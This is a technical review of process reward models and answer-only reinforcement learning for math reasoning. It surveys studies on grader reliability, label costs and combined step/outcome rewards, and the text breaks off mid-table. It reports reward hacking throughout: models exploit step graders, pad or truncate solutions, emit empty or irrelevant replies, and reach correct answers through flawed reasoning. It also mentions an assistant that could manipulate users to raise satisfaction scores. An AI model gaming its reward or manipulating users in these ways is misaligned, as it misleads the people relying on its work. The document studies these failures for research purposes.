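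### Checks that don't use the answer

A grader that never sees an answer key can't inherit the key's mistakes. Gadetsky and colleagues train such a grader, which they call an unsupervised PRM, without rollouts or human labels. They give a language model a solution with a plus sign after each step before a possible error and a minus sign after the error itself. The probabilities that the model assigns to these signs give a score for each possible position j:

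score(j) = log p(+ after step 1) + … + log p(+ after step j − 1) + log p(− after step j).

Suppose the model reads the 10101 solution and assigns a plus sign a probability of 95% after step 1, 90% after step 2 and 40% after step 3. The probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.51, more than all the other possibilities combined. If the model treated 481 as prime and assigned the plus sign 95% after step 3, that probability would be only 0.04. The method relies entirely on the model's existing judgment of which steps are valid.

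To get more reliable scores, Gadetsky and colleagues have the model assess several solutions in one text, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. They then train the PRM to choose error positions that score well together. Picking the best-scoring position in each solution separately gives an average first-error F1 of 37.2, while the trained PRM reaches 48.4. The joint score can be very high when every solution in the text has the same label, right or wrong, so the researchers had to add a correction.

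The unsupervised PRM was harder to exploit as a training reward than a PRM trained on human labels for the same solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to exploit the human-labelled PRM, and training collapsed within 50 iterations. With the unsupervised PRM, training ran to the end. Both PRMs failed this way with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, although the unsupervised one tended to last longer. The reason for the difference between the PRMs has not been established. The result concerns final-answer accuracy, so it doesn't show that the reasoning became more valid.

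Formal verification is even more independent. A proof checker applies fixed rules to statements in a precise language, so it would reject the claim that 481 is prime even if a language model had labeled it correct. LeanPRM gets its labels this way, using the formal language Lean. These labels also avoid the main weakness of rollouts, because they don't depend on whether any model can finish the solution.

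The hard part is translating ordinary mathematical prose into the formal language, because the checker can guarantee only what the translation contains. If the translation of the cancelled sixes is just "16/64 = 1/4", the checker will accept it, because the equation is true. The checker can expose the flaw only if the translation includes the rule that matching digits cancel, which 16/62 disproves. A language model doing the translation may silently replace the bad argument with a good one. A strict checker can also reject steps that a human reader would accept, as LeanPRM's results on ProcessBench suggest.

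### What the labels cost

The schemes need very different amounts of computation. This table gives the first-error F1 for each scheme with ProcessBench results. All the graders are 7B models except the unsupervised PRM's, which is 14B. The table omits CRM because it was tested on choosing answers.

| Scheme | Completions | What a judge has to read | Training solutions | First-error F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
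| Consensus filtering | 8 per step | Every solution | 1.5 million after filtering | 73.5 |
| Corrections and revised labels | 8 per step | Every successful completion | 128,000 | 57.4 |
| SCAN | 64 or 128 per problem, then 8 per step of failed solutions | Nothing | 197,000 | 59.1 |
| Weighted average of prefixes | None | Nothing | 445,000 | 40.2 |
| Unsupervised PRM | None | Every solution | PRM800K, without its labels | 48.4 |

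The scores aren't a fair ranking of the methods, because the graders were trained on different solutions and the unsupervised PRM has twice as many parameters as the others.

Consensus filtering needs by far the most compute. With 3 million solutions and eight completions per step, it requires more than 24 million completions, since some solutions have several steps, and a 72-billion-parameter judge also has to read every solution. Xie and colleagues labelled about a million steps, which implies up to 8 million completions, and their smaller judge had to read all the successful ones. SCAN's 197,000 solutions took 374.5 GPU-hours, or about two days on a machine with eight GPUs. The unsupervised PRM took about 5.5 hours to train on eight newer GPUs, only about 1.25 hours longer than a PRM trained on the human labels.

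Developers can also combine the repairs. When Ding and colleagues applied SCAN before consensus filtering, again with 100,000 solutions and QwQ-32B as the judge, F1 rose from 52.5 to 60.8. Cleaner rollout labels thus helped even when a capable judge checked them, and producing them takes much less compute than producing another million solutions.

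## Does rewarding only final answers teach valid reasoning?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no step labels, because it rewards only the final answer. It might still teach valid reasoning, because valid steps usually lead to right answers more often than invalid ones do. Evidence since 2022 suggests that this partly works. Answer rewards can improve reasoning when better reasoning produces more right answers, but they do little to correct flaws that don't change the answer.

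### An early comparison

Uesato and colleagues tested this in 2022 on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They trained one version to imitate the human-written solutions in the dataset. The other started with only five worked examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, a program kept those with the right final answer, and the researchers trained the model on them. They ran this cycle five times and kept the best of the resulting models.

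| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a flawed step | Range between annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8% to 18.0% |
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9% to 31.7% |

The low end of each range counts only solutions that both annotators judged flawed, and the high end counts those that at least one judged flawed. The ranges overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the answer-only model did worse at both ends.

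This doesn't show that answer rewards made the reasoning worse, because the two models started from different places and the answer-only model may have kept flaws it already had. A cleaner test is to compare the model that had imitated human solutions before and after adding answer-only training. Wrong answers fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change well within the noise.

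The outcome reward model (ORM) had learned only to predict whether a solution's final answer was right, yet its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time and with answer-based labels, the kind it had trained on, only 77% of the time. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an ORM's training data labels the correct opening steps of a failed solution "wrong", and a grader that reads only those steps can't foresee a later mistake. However, the researchers found a similar gap when they looked only at the last step, where the two kinds of label should differ mainly on solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. They suspect it is easier for a model to learn to recognize correct steps than to work out the answer internally and compare it with the solution's.

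If so, training on solutions selected by an ORM could produce better reasoning than training on those selected by the answer check used to train the ORM. When the researchers selected training solutions by ORM score instead of by the answer check, the share of correct-answer solutions with flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. In both cases, an ORM also picked the final solutions.

Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to mathematics. They contrast it with an assistant that learns from users' reported satisfaction. The assistant could raise that satisfaction by manipulating users, so a grader trained on those outcomes might learn to score manipulation highly.

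### A theorem about averages

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues argue that answer rewards do favour valid reasoning. They prove a version of this for GRPO, the algorithm that compares each solution's reward with the average for its group. The proof has two premises:

- Valid solutions reach the right answer with probability α and invalid ones with probability β, and α is greater than β.
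- The group is large enough for its mean reward μ and standard deviation σ to settle near their expected values, and the rewards in it are not all the same.

A valid solution here is one whose reasoning is both accurate and complete. If a share p of the solutions is valid, the mean reward is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

Putting this into GRPO's formula gives the average advantage of each kind of solution:

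valid: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

invalid: −p(α − β) / σ

Because α is greater than β, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training makes valid solutions more likely on average. Wen and colleagues conclude that p keeps rising.

Suppose 30% of solutions are valid, α is 0.9 and β is 0.4 (invented figures). The mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.497, so valid solutions get an average advantage of +0.70 and invalid ones −0.30. For 100 solutions, those averages break down like this:

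| Reasoning | Final answer | Solutions | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Marked right | 27 | +0.90 |
| Valid | Marked wrong | 3 | −1.11 |
| Invalid | Marked right | 28 | +0.90 |
| Invalid | Marked wrong | 42 | −1.11 |

The theorem holds in this example, but each of the 28 flawed successes receives +0.90, the same as a valid success. The flawed successes also slightly outnumber the valid ones. Training discourages invalid reasoning only through the 42 solutions that failed.

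Invalid reasoning that rarely fails escapes that pressure. Suppose a seventh of the invalid solutions use a shortcut that succeeds 95% of the time, and the rest succeed 31% of the time. Invalid solutions still succeed 40% of the time overall, so the premises hold. But the shortcut's average advantage is (0.95 − 0.55) / 0.497 = +0.80, which is higher than the +0.70 for valid reasoning.

The first premise can also stop being true during training. As training removes the less successful kinds of invalid reasoning, the shortcut makes up a larger share of the remaining invalid solutions, and β rises. Once the shortcut accounts for more than about 92% of the invalid solutions, β exceeds α, and the average update starts to favour invalid reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall as coincidental successes disappear, but their proof doesn't establish this. They acknowledge that a base model's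 biases may happen to produce right answers, and that training could then reinforce those biases.

A shortcut can succeed more often than valid reasoning mainly because correct answers are sometimes marked wrong. A complete and valid solution ends in the right answer, so with perfect marking α would be 1 and a shortcut could at best tie. Rule-based checkers make enough errors to lower α to about 0.9.

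Training on final answers strengthens a model's choice of method, but the model may make mistakes when carrying that method out. If it executes a sound method correctly 80% of the time, that method earns less credit on average than a shortcut that gives the right answer on 95% of the training problems, even if every answer is marked accurately.

### Which choices the reward strengthens

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse these choices directly. In their simplified setting, a model picks one of several fixed operations at each step, and a checker looks only at the final output. They compare how often the model succeeds with and without a given operation at a given step:

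ρ = P(success | it picks the operation) / P(success | it picks another).

They prove that the expected update makes the operation more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. Whether the operation is valid matters only through its effect on success. If every correct operation keeps a clear advantage throughout training, the model learns the whole correct sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of the sequence's length. This growth is manageable compared with the exponential growth that can otherwise occur.

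The size of the advantage depends on how much an incorrect step lowers the chance of success. Suppose each incorrect step multiplies that chance by λ. Then ρ for the correct step is at least 1/λ. If λ is 0.5, the correct step at least doubles the chance of success, and the model learns it quickly. As λ approaches 1, the guaranteed advantage disappears, as it does for harmless errors. A model that writes 3.4 buses instead of 3.25 and rounds up to 4 still gets the right answer, so an answer reward does almost nothing to make it divide more carefully.

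Barzilai and colleagues also construct a tiny problem in which a model learns the wrong method even though a perfect one is available. The input is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two digits, each 1 or 2. The checker always accepts "1, 1", accepts "2, 2" only when the input is 1, and rejects mixed pairs. Writing only 1s is therefore always right, while writing only 2s is right half the time.

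Let p be the probability that the untrained model writes 1 at each step. If it starts with 1, it succeeds with probability p, because the second digit must also be 1. If it starts with 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Starting with 1 is more likely to succeed only if p is above 1/3. A model that starts at p = 0.2 rarely follows the correct first step, 1, with the correct second step, so it succeeds 20% of the time after writing 1 first and 40% of the time after writing 2 first. Training therefore favours the 2s, and accuracy settles at 50%.

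The choice of training problems can also affect whether answer rewards teach valid reasoning. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) prove that answer rewards alone can teach a single-layer transformer to trace a path through a graph step by step, and that the model can then handle longer paths than it trained on. This happens only if enough of the training problems need few steps; otherwise, learning becomes infeasible.

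### Counting only well-argued answers

These theorems describe idealized training, so experiments are needed to tell whether real models meet their conditions. Much of the debate concerns a measure called Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts at a problem is right. Models trained with RLVR usually score higher than their base models when K is small, but the base models often match or overtake them when K is large. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only helps a model find solutions it could already write.

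*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that when answers are numeric, pass@K increasingly rewards luck as K, the number of attempts per problem, grows. On the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts each.

Wen and colleagues propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a model judge approves the reasoning ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written working). Both measures use the same estimate. If c of n sampled solutions count as successes, then

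P(at least one success in K) = 1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K solutions from n. For Pass@K, c is the number of right answers. For CoT-Pass@K, it is the number of right answers with approved reasoning.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 judged each solution three times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the base model caught up on Pass@K, which checks only final answers. It stayed well behind on CoT-Pass@K, which also requires correct reasoning, even at K = 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

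The base model reached one of its correct answers through the kind of invalid reasoning the judge was meant to filter out. The problem concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The model wrongly claimed that such a rhombus must be a square, then wrongly placed the crossing point on the hyperbola, but still gave the right answer, 480.

The advantage was less apparent on two easier sets of problems, which the base model could already solve within a few attempts. On Minerva, which includes many physics questions, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues attribute this to training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

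They also repeated the RLVR training and judged solutions throughout. The share of right answers with approved reasoning began to rise almost immediately, and CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 AIME improved within the first 20 training steps. But reasoning improved more slowly than answers. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of its solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

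GRPO can do little to correct those remaining flaws. Once every solution in a group has the right answer, the theorem's second premise fails and the question no longer contributes to training, even if some of the reasoning is bad.

### What the judge overlooks

The case for CoT-Pass@K depends on how reliable its judge is. Wen and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts by hand on some difficult problems and considered it fairly reliable. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) tested it more systematically in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* by damaging 720 solutions with correct answers from newer Qwen models. In one version, they changed a single number in the middle of the reasoning. In another, they deleted the last quarter of it and reattached the answer.

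The judge Wen and colleagues used accepted 90% of the untouched solutions and 92% of those with a changed number. Two larger judges accepted 93% and 98% of the solutions, with or without the change. Deleting the last quarter of each solution also made little difference. The larger judges' acceptance rates fell sharply only when the final answer was wrong, and rose again if the wrong answer also appeared throughout the reasoning. The original judge accepted most solutions with wrong final answers too.

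This weakens the evidence for CoT-Pass@K but doesn't overturn it. One altered number in a long and otherwise sound solution can pass for a typing error, whereas mistaking a rhombus for a square ruins the argument. The measure also separated models of the generation that Wen and colleagues studied. With one of the larger judges, CoT-Pass@K was on average 19.7 points below Pass@K for Qwen2.5 models, but only 4.1 points below for newer models. Newer models could reason better, or the judge could be approving nearly anything with a right answer. The measure can't distinguish these two explanations. The AIME results are therefore decent evidence that RLVR reduced gross errors in one 32-billion-parameter model, but weak evidence about subtle errors.

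Other studies that rely on model judges have similar problems. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K and had GPT-4o look for errors in its reasoning. Among the problems the model could solve only after RLVR, about 85% had a solution in which GPT-4o found no error. But GPT-4o correctly identified the type of error in only 57.8% of a set of human-labelled solutions. The researchers describe the improvement as local coherence, meaning fewer visible errors, and warn against treating it as validity.

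*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) reports that the effect varied with model size. In a sample of 80 solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model, the share with a derivation error fell from 85% before RLVR to 47.5% after it. A 3-billion-parameter model largely stopped writing out its reasoning, and the share of its solutions with no reasoning rose from 27.5% to 96%. The smaller model's change is roughly what the analysis by Barzilai and colleagues would predict if its written steps were too unreliable to improve its answers.

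### Tests that don't ask for a verdict

Another approach is to look for changes inside the model. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through 13 checkpoints of RLVR training. They planted arithmetic errors in correct solutions and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect the errors from the model's internal activity. For the main type of error, the chance that a probe ranked a faulty solution above a clean one stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, with no clear trend, while the model's first-try accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. The model's internal signal of calculation errors therefore did not become clearer as its answers improved.

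The gain in accuracy was small, though, and the first checkpoint came after 200 training steps. Wen and colleagues' clearest evidence that reasoning had begun to improve came from their first 20 steps. The two training runs aren't directly comparable, but an early change in OLMo could have ended before the measurements began.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) present the strongest counter-evidence in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They ask whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning and whether someone else could get the answer from that reasoning.

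For the first question, they cut the reasoning off after k tokens and make the model answer immediately. Let p_k be the probability of the model's eventual answer at that point, and p_T its probability after all T tokens. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

CIR = [JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)] / T,

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. If a model gives its answer a probability of 95% at the start of the reasoning and 95% throughout, CIR is zero, and the reasoning made no difference.

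For the second question, they delete the answer from the reasoning and have GPT-4o-mini follow the remaining reasoning to an answer, once with the original question and once without it. The sufficiency of reasoning (SR) is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Reasoning that contains everything relevant should lead to the same answer either way.

Neither measure tests validity. A solution that clearly states a false rule and relies on it could score high on both, and a sound proof that a model writes after settling on the answer would have a CIR near zero. A low SR is still a bad sign for validity, because vague reasoning contains few definite steps to check.

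Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically checkable puzzles and exercises. Accuracy generally improved, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On a matrix puzzle, the model's answers improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

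On many of these tasks, the model apparently didn't need written reasoning. The researchers repeated the training with a prompt that made the model answer immediately. Where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the model that answered immediately did about as well as the one that reasoned first, and on average slightly better. Where at least one measure had ended high, reasoning first gave a gain of about 18 percentage points.

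Results were better when the task required real working. On the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. On the ReasoningGym tasks, CIR and SR rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks, while SR generally improved for a 7-billion-parameter model.

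These findings are easier to reconcile with those of Wen and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest. Competition mathematics is hard to do without written steps, so rewarding correct answers indirectly rewards good steps. Rotating a small matrix may require no written steps, in which case what the model writes before its answer doesn't affect the reward.

The model's starting point also mattered, as it does in the theory. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on a few solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini, without supervising the final answers. After only 64 such examples, the same answer-only training raised CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65. Accuracy had levelled off at about 30% without examples, but finished between roughly 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Answer rewards could therefore preserve and strengthen good reasoning the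 model had already begun to write. Rewarding CIR or SR along with the answer also raised both measures without lowering accuracy.

### Right answers that teach nothing

On some problems, right answers reached through flawed reasoning keep earning rewards, and the model never learns to solve the problem. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), Chen, He and Zhao trained three small models with GRPO and tracked the problems each model initially solved less than 10% of the time. Each model got at least one right answer during training on 17% to 30% of these problems but still solved each one less than 10% of the time at the end. The researchers call these problems unlearnable.

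Their example problem is to find the volume of the region where |x + y + z| + |x + y − z| ≤ 8 and x, y and z are not negative. The model described the region as a flat square with corners at points such as (0, 0, −8), even though z cannot be negative. It calculated an area of 256, multiplied by an unexplained 1/8 and got 32, the right answer. The region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4.

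Chen and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score the reasoning in solutions with correct final answers from 0 to 5. On hard problems that the model eventually learned, the scores improved substantially early in training. On unlearnable problems, many scores stayed low. Every solution had a correct answer, so there is less concern that the judge was mostly following the final answer. However, GPT-5-mini may still have scored more harshly on problems it found difficult.

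Flawed rewards alone don't explain the failure to learn some problems. Ensuring that every group included a right answer didn't help, and neither did training on correct solutions from another source. Chen and colleagues found that the updates from these unlearnable problems had little in common with updates from the rest of the training data. Progress on other problems therefore didn't carry over to them, and rewarding a lucky solution to one of them probably had little effect on other problems.

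Longer training did not help. The reward on some unlearnable problems eventually jumped, but performance on held-out problems fell at the same time, which suggests that the model had memorized answers instead of learning how to reach them.

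## What happens when step scores and final answers are rewarded together?

Training on final answers leaves flaws in the reasoning that don't change the answer. A step grader can detect some of them, but simply adding its scores to the answer reward usually works badly, because models learn to raise their step scores without solving more problems. Most of the methods that work better use the step grader in a more limited way, such as to choose which solutions to train on.

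### Adding up the scores

The simplest combined reward is

R = outcome + λ × (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_T),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, s_t is the grader's score for step t, and λ sets how much the steps count.

Suppose λ, the weight on the summed step scores, is 0.2, and a ten-step solution makes one mistake and gets the wrong answer. The step grader scores the bad step 0.1 and the other nine 0.95, so the reward is 0.2 × 8.65 = 1.73. A three-step solution to the same problem gets the right answer, and each step scores 0.95, so its reward is 1 + 0.2 × 2.85 = 1.57. The wrong solution earns more, even though the step grader and the answer check were both correct.

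The sum favours long solutions. Each extra step that scores 0.95 adds 0.19 to the reward, so six harmless remarks are worth more than a right answer. Lowering λ only increases the number of remarks needed. Replacing the sum with the average or the lowest score fixes this example:

| Step scores combined by | Wrong answer, one bad step in ten | Right answer, three sound steps | Right answer, one bad step in three |
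|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.73 | 1.57 | 1.40 |
| Average | 0.17 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| Lowest score | 0.02 | 1.19 | 1.02 |

With the average or the lowest score, a wrong solution can't outscore a right one as long as λ is below 1. But this protects less than it seems to, because GRPO compares solutions only within a group. If all the answers in a group are wrong, the advantage of solution i is

A_i = (λS_i − λμ_S) / (λσ_S) = (S_i − μ_S) / σ_S,

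where S_i is its combined step score, and μ_S and σ_S are the group's mean and standard deviation. λ cancels out. However small λ is, the step grader alone decides what the model learns from that problem, and a gap between scores of 0.86 and 0.87 can matter as much as the gap between a right answer and a wrong one. The same thing happens when all the answers are right. There it could be useful, since an answer reward teaches nothing in such a group.

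*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes centring the step scores of wrong solutions by subtracting the average for the wrong solutions in the group, then adding the result to an advantage based on the final answers. The step scores can then rank wrong solutions against each other without favouring wrong solutions as a whole.

### Rewarding changes in value

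Padding also stops paying if the model earns the change in a value score instead of the score itself. As with the progress rewards described earlier, the intermediate values cancel, or telescope. However many steps there are, the total is V_T − V_0, the value of the finished solution minus the value of the problem. If V_T comes from the answer check, the combined reward becomes

R = outcome + λ × (outcome − V_0) = (1 + λ) × outcome − λV_0.

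V_0 is the same for every solution to the problem, so the total reward ranks solutions exactly as the answer check does. Solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed steps therefore keep their full reward.

If V_T is instead the grader's own estimate, a wrong solution can earn a high total whenever that final estimate is too high. The method also needs a grader that estimates value, rather than one that judges whether each step is valid. Suppose a validity grader scores three steps 0.95, 0.1 and 0.95. The changes are −0.85 and +0.85, so the third step's reward cancels the second step's penalty, even if the model never corrected the error.

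### What models learned from combined rewards

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) tests combined rewards on URSA-8B, a model that solves problems with diagrams. One version added the average step score to the outcome reward, and another gave each step its own score as well. On 500 held-out questions, both did worse than a version trained on answers alone. Their solutions also became shorter, with fewer steps.

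The researchers blame the step labels. In a failed solution, steps after the first error rarely lead to a right answer, so the PRM had learned to give late steps low scores. The model could earn higher scores by writing less and relying on simple patterns in the question.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) saw the opposite in *Beyond Correctness* when they added average step scores to the outcome reward. Their model's solutions grew uncontrollably long, with wordy and repetitive steps. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 47.3% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.9% when trained on answers alone. The gap was larger for a smaller Llama model, at 15.7% compared with 23.6%.

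The two results are compatible because an extra step raises the average score only if it scores above that average. One bad step lowers the average to 0.67 in a three-step solution but only to 0.87 in a ten-step one, so a model can raise its average by adding steps that the grader scores highly. If the grader gives late steps low scores, the model gets a higher average by stopping early.

Summed scores failed faster. In reinforcement learning, a step usually receives credit for its own reward and all later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, show what this does to a nine-step solution from their training data, in which the first three steps only plan. Their grader gives bad steps negative scores. The last column shows the credit under their own method, PURE:

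| Step | Grader's score | Credit from summing | Credit under PURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summing the step scores strongly rewards planning and penalizes every attempt to solve the problem, so the model learned to plan without solving anything. Training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Rewarding correct final answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the collapse.

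*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a fourth reward, which failed in another way. It rewarded the model for the proportion of steps that came before the first error. The model learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest, since the grader did not penalize missing steps, even those a reader would want to see. Accuracy rose at first and then stalled.

### What to do when the graders disagree

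Later designs treat the two kinds of conflict differently:

| Design | Right answer, bad step | Wrong answer, mostly good steps |
|---|---|---|
| Use the lowest step score | Low step reward, plus the answer reward if there is one | Low reward |
| Train only where the graders agree | Usually left out | Left out in one version |
| Reduce the reward for flawed successes | Partial reward | No reward |
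| Reward each part separately | Answer credit everywhere, less credit for the bad part | Answer penalty everywhere, more credit for the good parts |

All four depend on the step grader noticing the bad step. If it doesn't, they treat a flawed success as a sound one.

### Taking the lowest score

PURE judges a solution by its worst step. If that is step w, the credit for step t is

lowest score from step t onwards, if t ≤ w; and 0 if t > w.

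Extra steps can't raise the lowest score, so padding earns nothing. In practice, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight,

e^(−s_t/τ) / (e^(−s_1/τ) + … + e^(−s_T/τ)),

and then add up the results as usual. The weight is largest for the worst step, and with a small τ almost nothing else counts. The table of credits above used τ = 1, which spreads the blame more widely than the 0.1 they used in training.

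In that table, every step loses credit, including the sound opening steps, and the first wrong step loses the most. Penalizing sound steps is one of the errors that step grading was supposed to fix. The researchers defend the penalty by arguing that the earlier steps led the model into the wrong one.

PURE kept training stable for much longer than summing did, but not indefinitely. When the model learned from step scores alone, it eventually began to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. In the main experiment, this started at training step 270. The grader scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a harmless opening gets a high score even if no solution follows. A different baseline led another model to put its entire solution into one enormous step.

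Answer rewards on 800 of the 8,000 training problems solved the problem of empty replies. They also gave the best average accuracy for all three base models:

| Base model | Untrained | Answers only | Step scores only | Step scores and some answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

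The combined method's lead in the last row is less impressive than it looks because it comes mostly from AMC23, a small set of competition problems, where the method scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60%. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods averaged within a point of each other. The gains for the other two base models are spread more evenly. With step scores, the model also learned faster, reaching the same accuracy on MATH problems in about 30% of the training steps.

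When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, including some answer rewards did not keep training stable. At step 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that happened to end in right answers. The answer check rewarded these solutions, and the PRM, which had not been trained on such text, didn't penalize them. Training collapsed by step 365. Giving these solutions no reward didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition detector missed.

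### Training only where the graders agree

PROF, a method from Ye and colleagues, uses step scores only to choose which solutions to train on. It samples more solutions than it needs and separates those with right answers from those with wrong ones. Among the right answers, it keeps the solutions with the highest average step scores. Among the wrong answers, one version keeps the solutions with the lowest step scores and another chooses at random. PROF keeps the two groups as close to equal in size as it can, then trains on the answer reward alone.

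A model can't gain much by padding here, because a higher step score only makes a solution more likely to stay in the data. PROF also drops right-answer solutions that consist of a single step or far too many. These are the average accuracies on the five benchmarks:

| Base model | Answers only | Answers plus step scores | PROF, filtering right answers only | PROF, filtering both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
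| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Filtering the correct answers helped in all three cases. Filtering the incorrect ones as well hurt the Llama model, perhaps because the PRM, a Qwen model, was less reliable on solutions from another model family. PROF still slightly outperformed rewarding answers alone when the grader was weaker. With a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM, the 7B model reached 51.0% when PROF filtered only the correct answers and 50.5% when it filtered both groups, compared with 49.9% for answers alone. The combined reward stayed below 48% with either PRM.

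The filter is fairly crude. Claude judged that 26% of the untrained 7B model's solutions with correct answers had flawed reasoning. Dropping the half with the lowest step scores removed 66% of these, whereas dropping half at random would have removed 50%. About 18% of the remaining solutions would still be flawed.

Claude found flaws in 6% of the right answers from the trained PROF model and 8% of those from the model trained on answer rewards alone. This difference is small compared with the drop from the earlier 26%, although the earlier measurement may have used different problems. Answer rewards alone seem to account for most of the drop.

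### Reducing the reward for flawed successes

Ding and colleagues reach a less favourable conclusion about answer rewards. They trained the same 7B base model, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. Accuracy rose, but the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. The studies used different judges and problems, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

Their method, FAPO, keeps the answer check in charge. A wrong answer earns −1 and a sound right answer earns 1, but a right answer with a flaw earns 0. GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages, so the effect on flawed successes depends on the rest of the group. Here are two invented groups of eight:

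| Solutions in the group | Advantage if sound | Advantage if a flawed success | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sound, 2 flawed successes, 5 wrong | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 5 sound, 2 flawed successes, 1 wrong | +0.71 | −0.71 | −2.12 |

A solution that reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning gains credit while wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, and loses credit once the reverse is true. The researchers intend this because they think such solutions help a weak model find right answers before it can justify them properly.

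However, the penalty does nothing in a group with no sound solutions. Every right answer there comes from flawed reasoning, and GRPO rescales the rewards to give these answers the same advantages as an ordinary answer check would. So on the problems that Chen, He and Zhao call unlearnable, right answers may keep coming from bad reasoning.

To find the flaws, Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter grader on 85,000 solutions with correct final answers, labelled by Qwen3-32B. The grader received more reward for placing an error close to the labelled step, so it couldn't get full reward just by guessing that a solution contained an error. On ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, it detected flawed ones with an F1 of 89.4, slightly better than Qwen3-32B's 87.8. Using the grader added less than 20% to training time.

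For a 32-billion-parameter model, the results were as follows. GPQA-Diamond is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Test | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, FAPO | Flawed share, answers only | Flawed share, FAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 42.4% | 15.5% | 7.1% |
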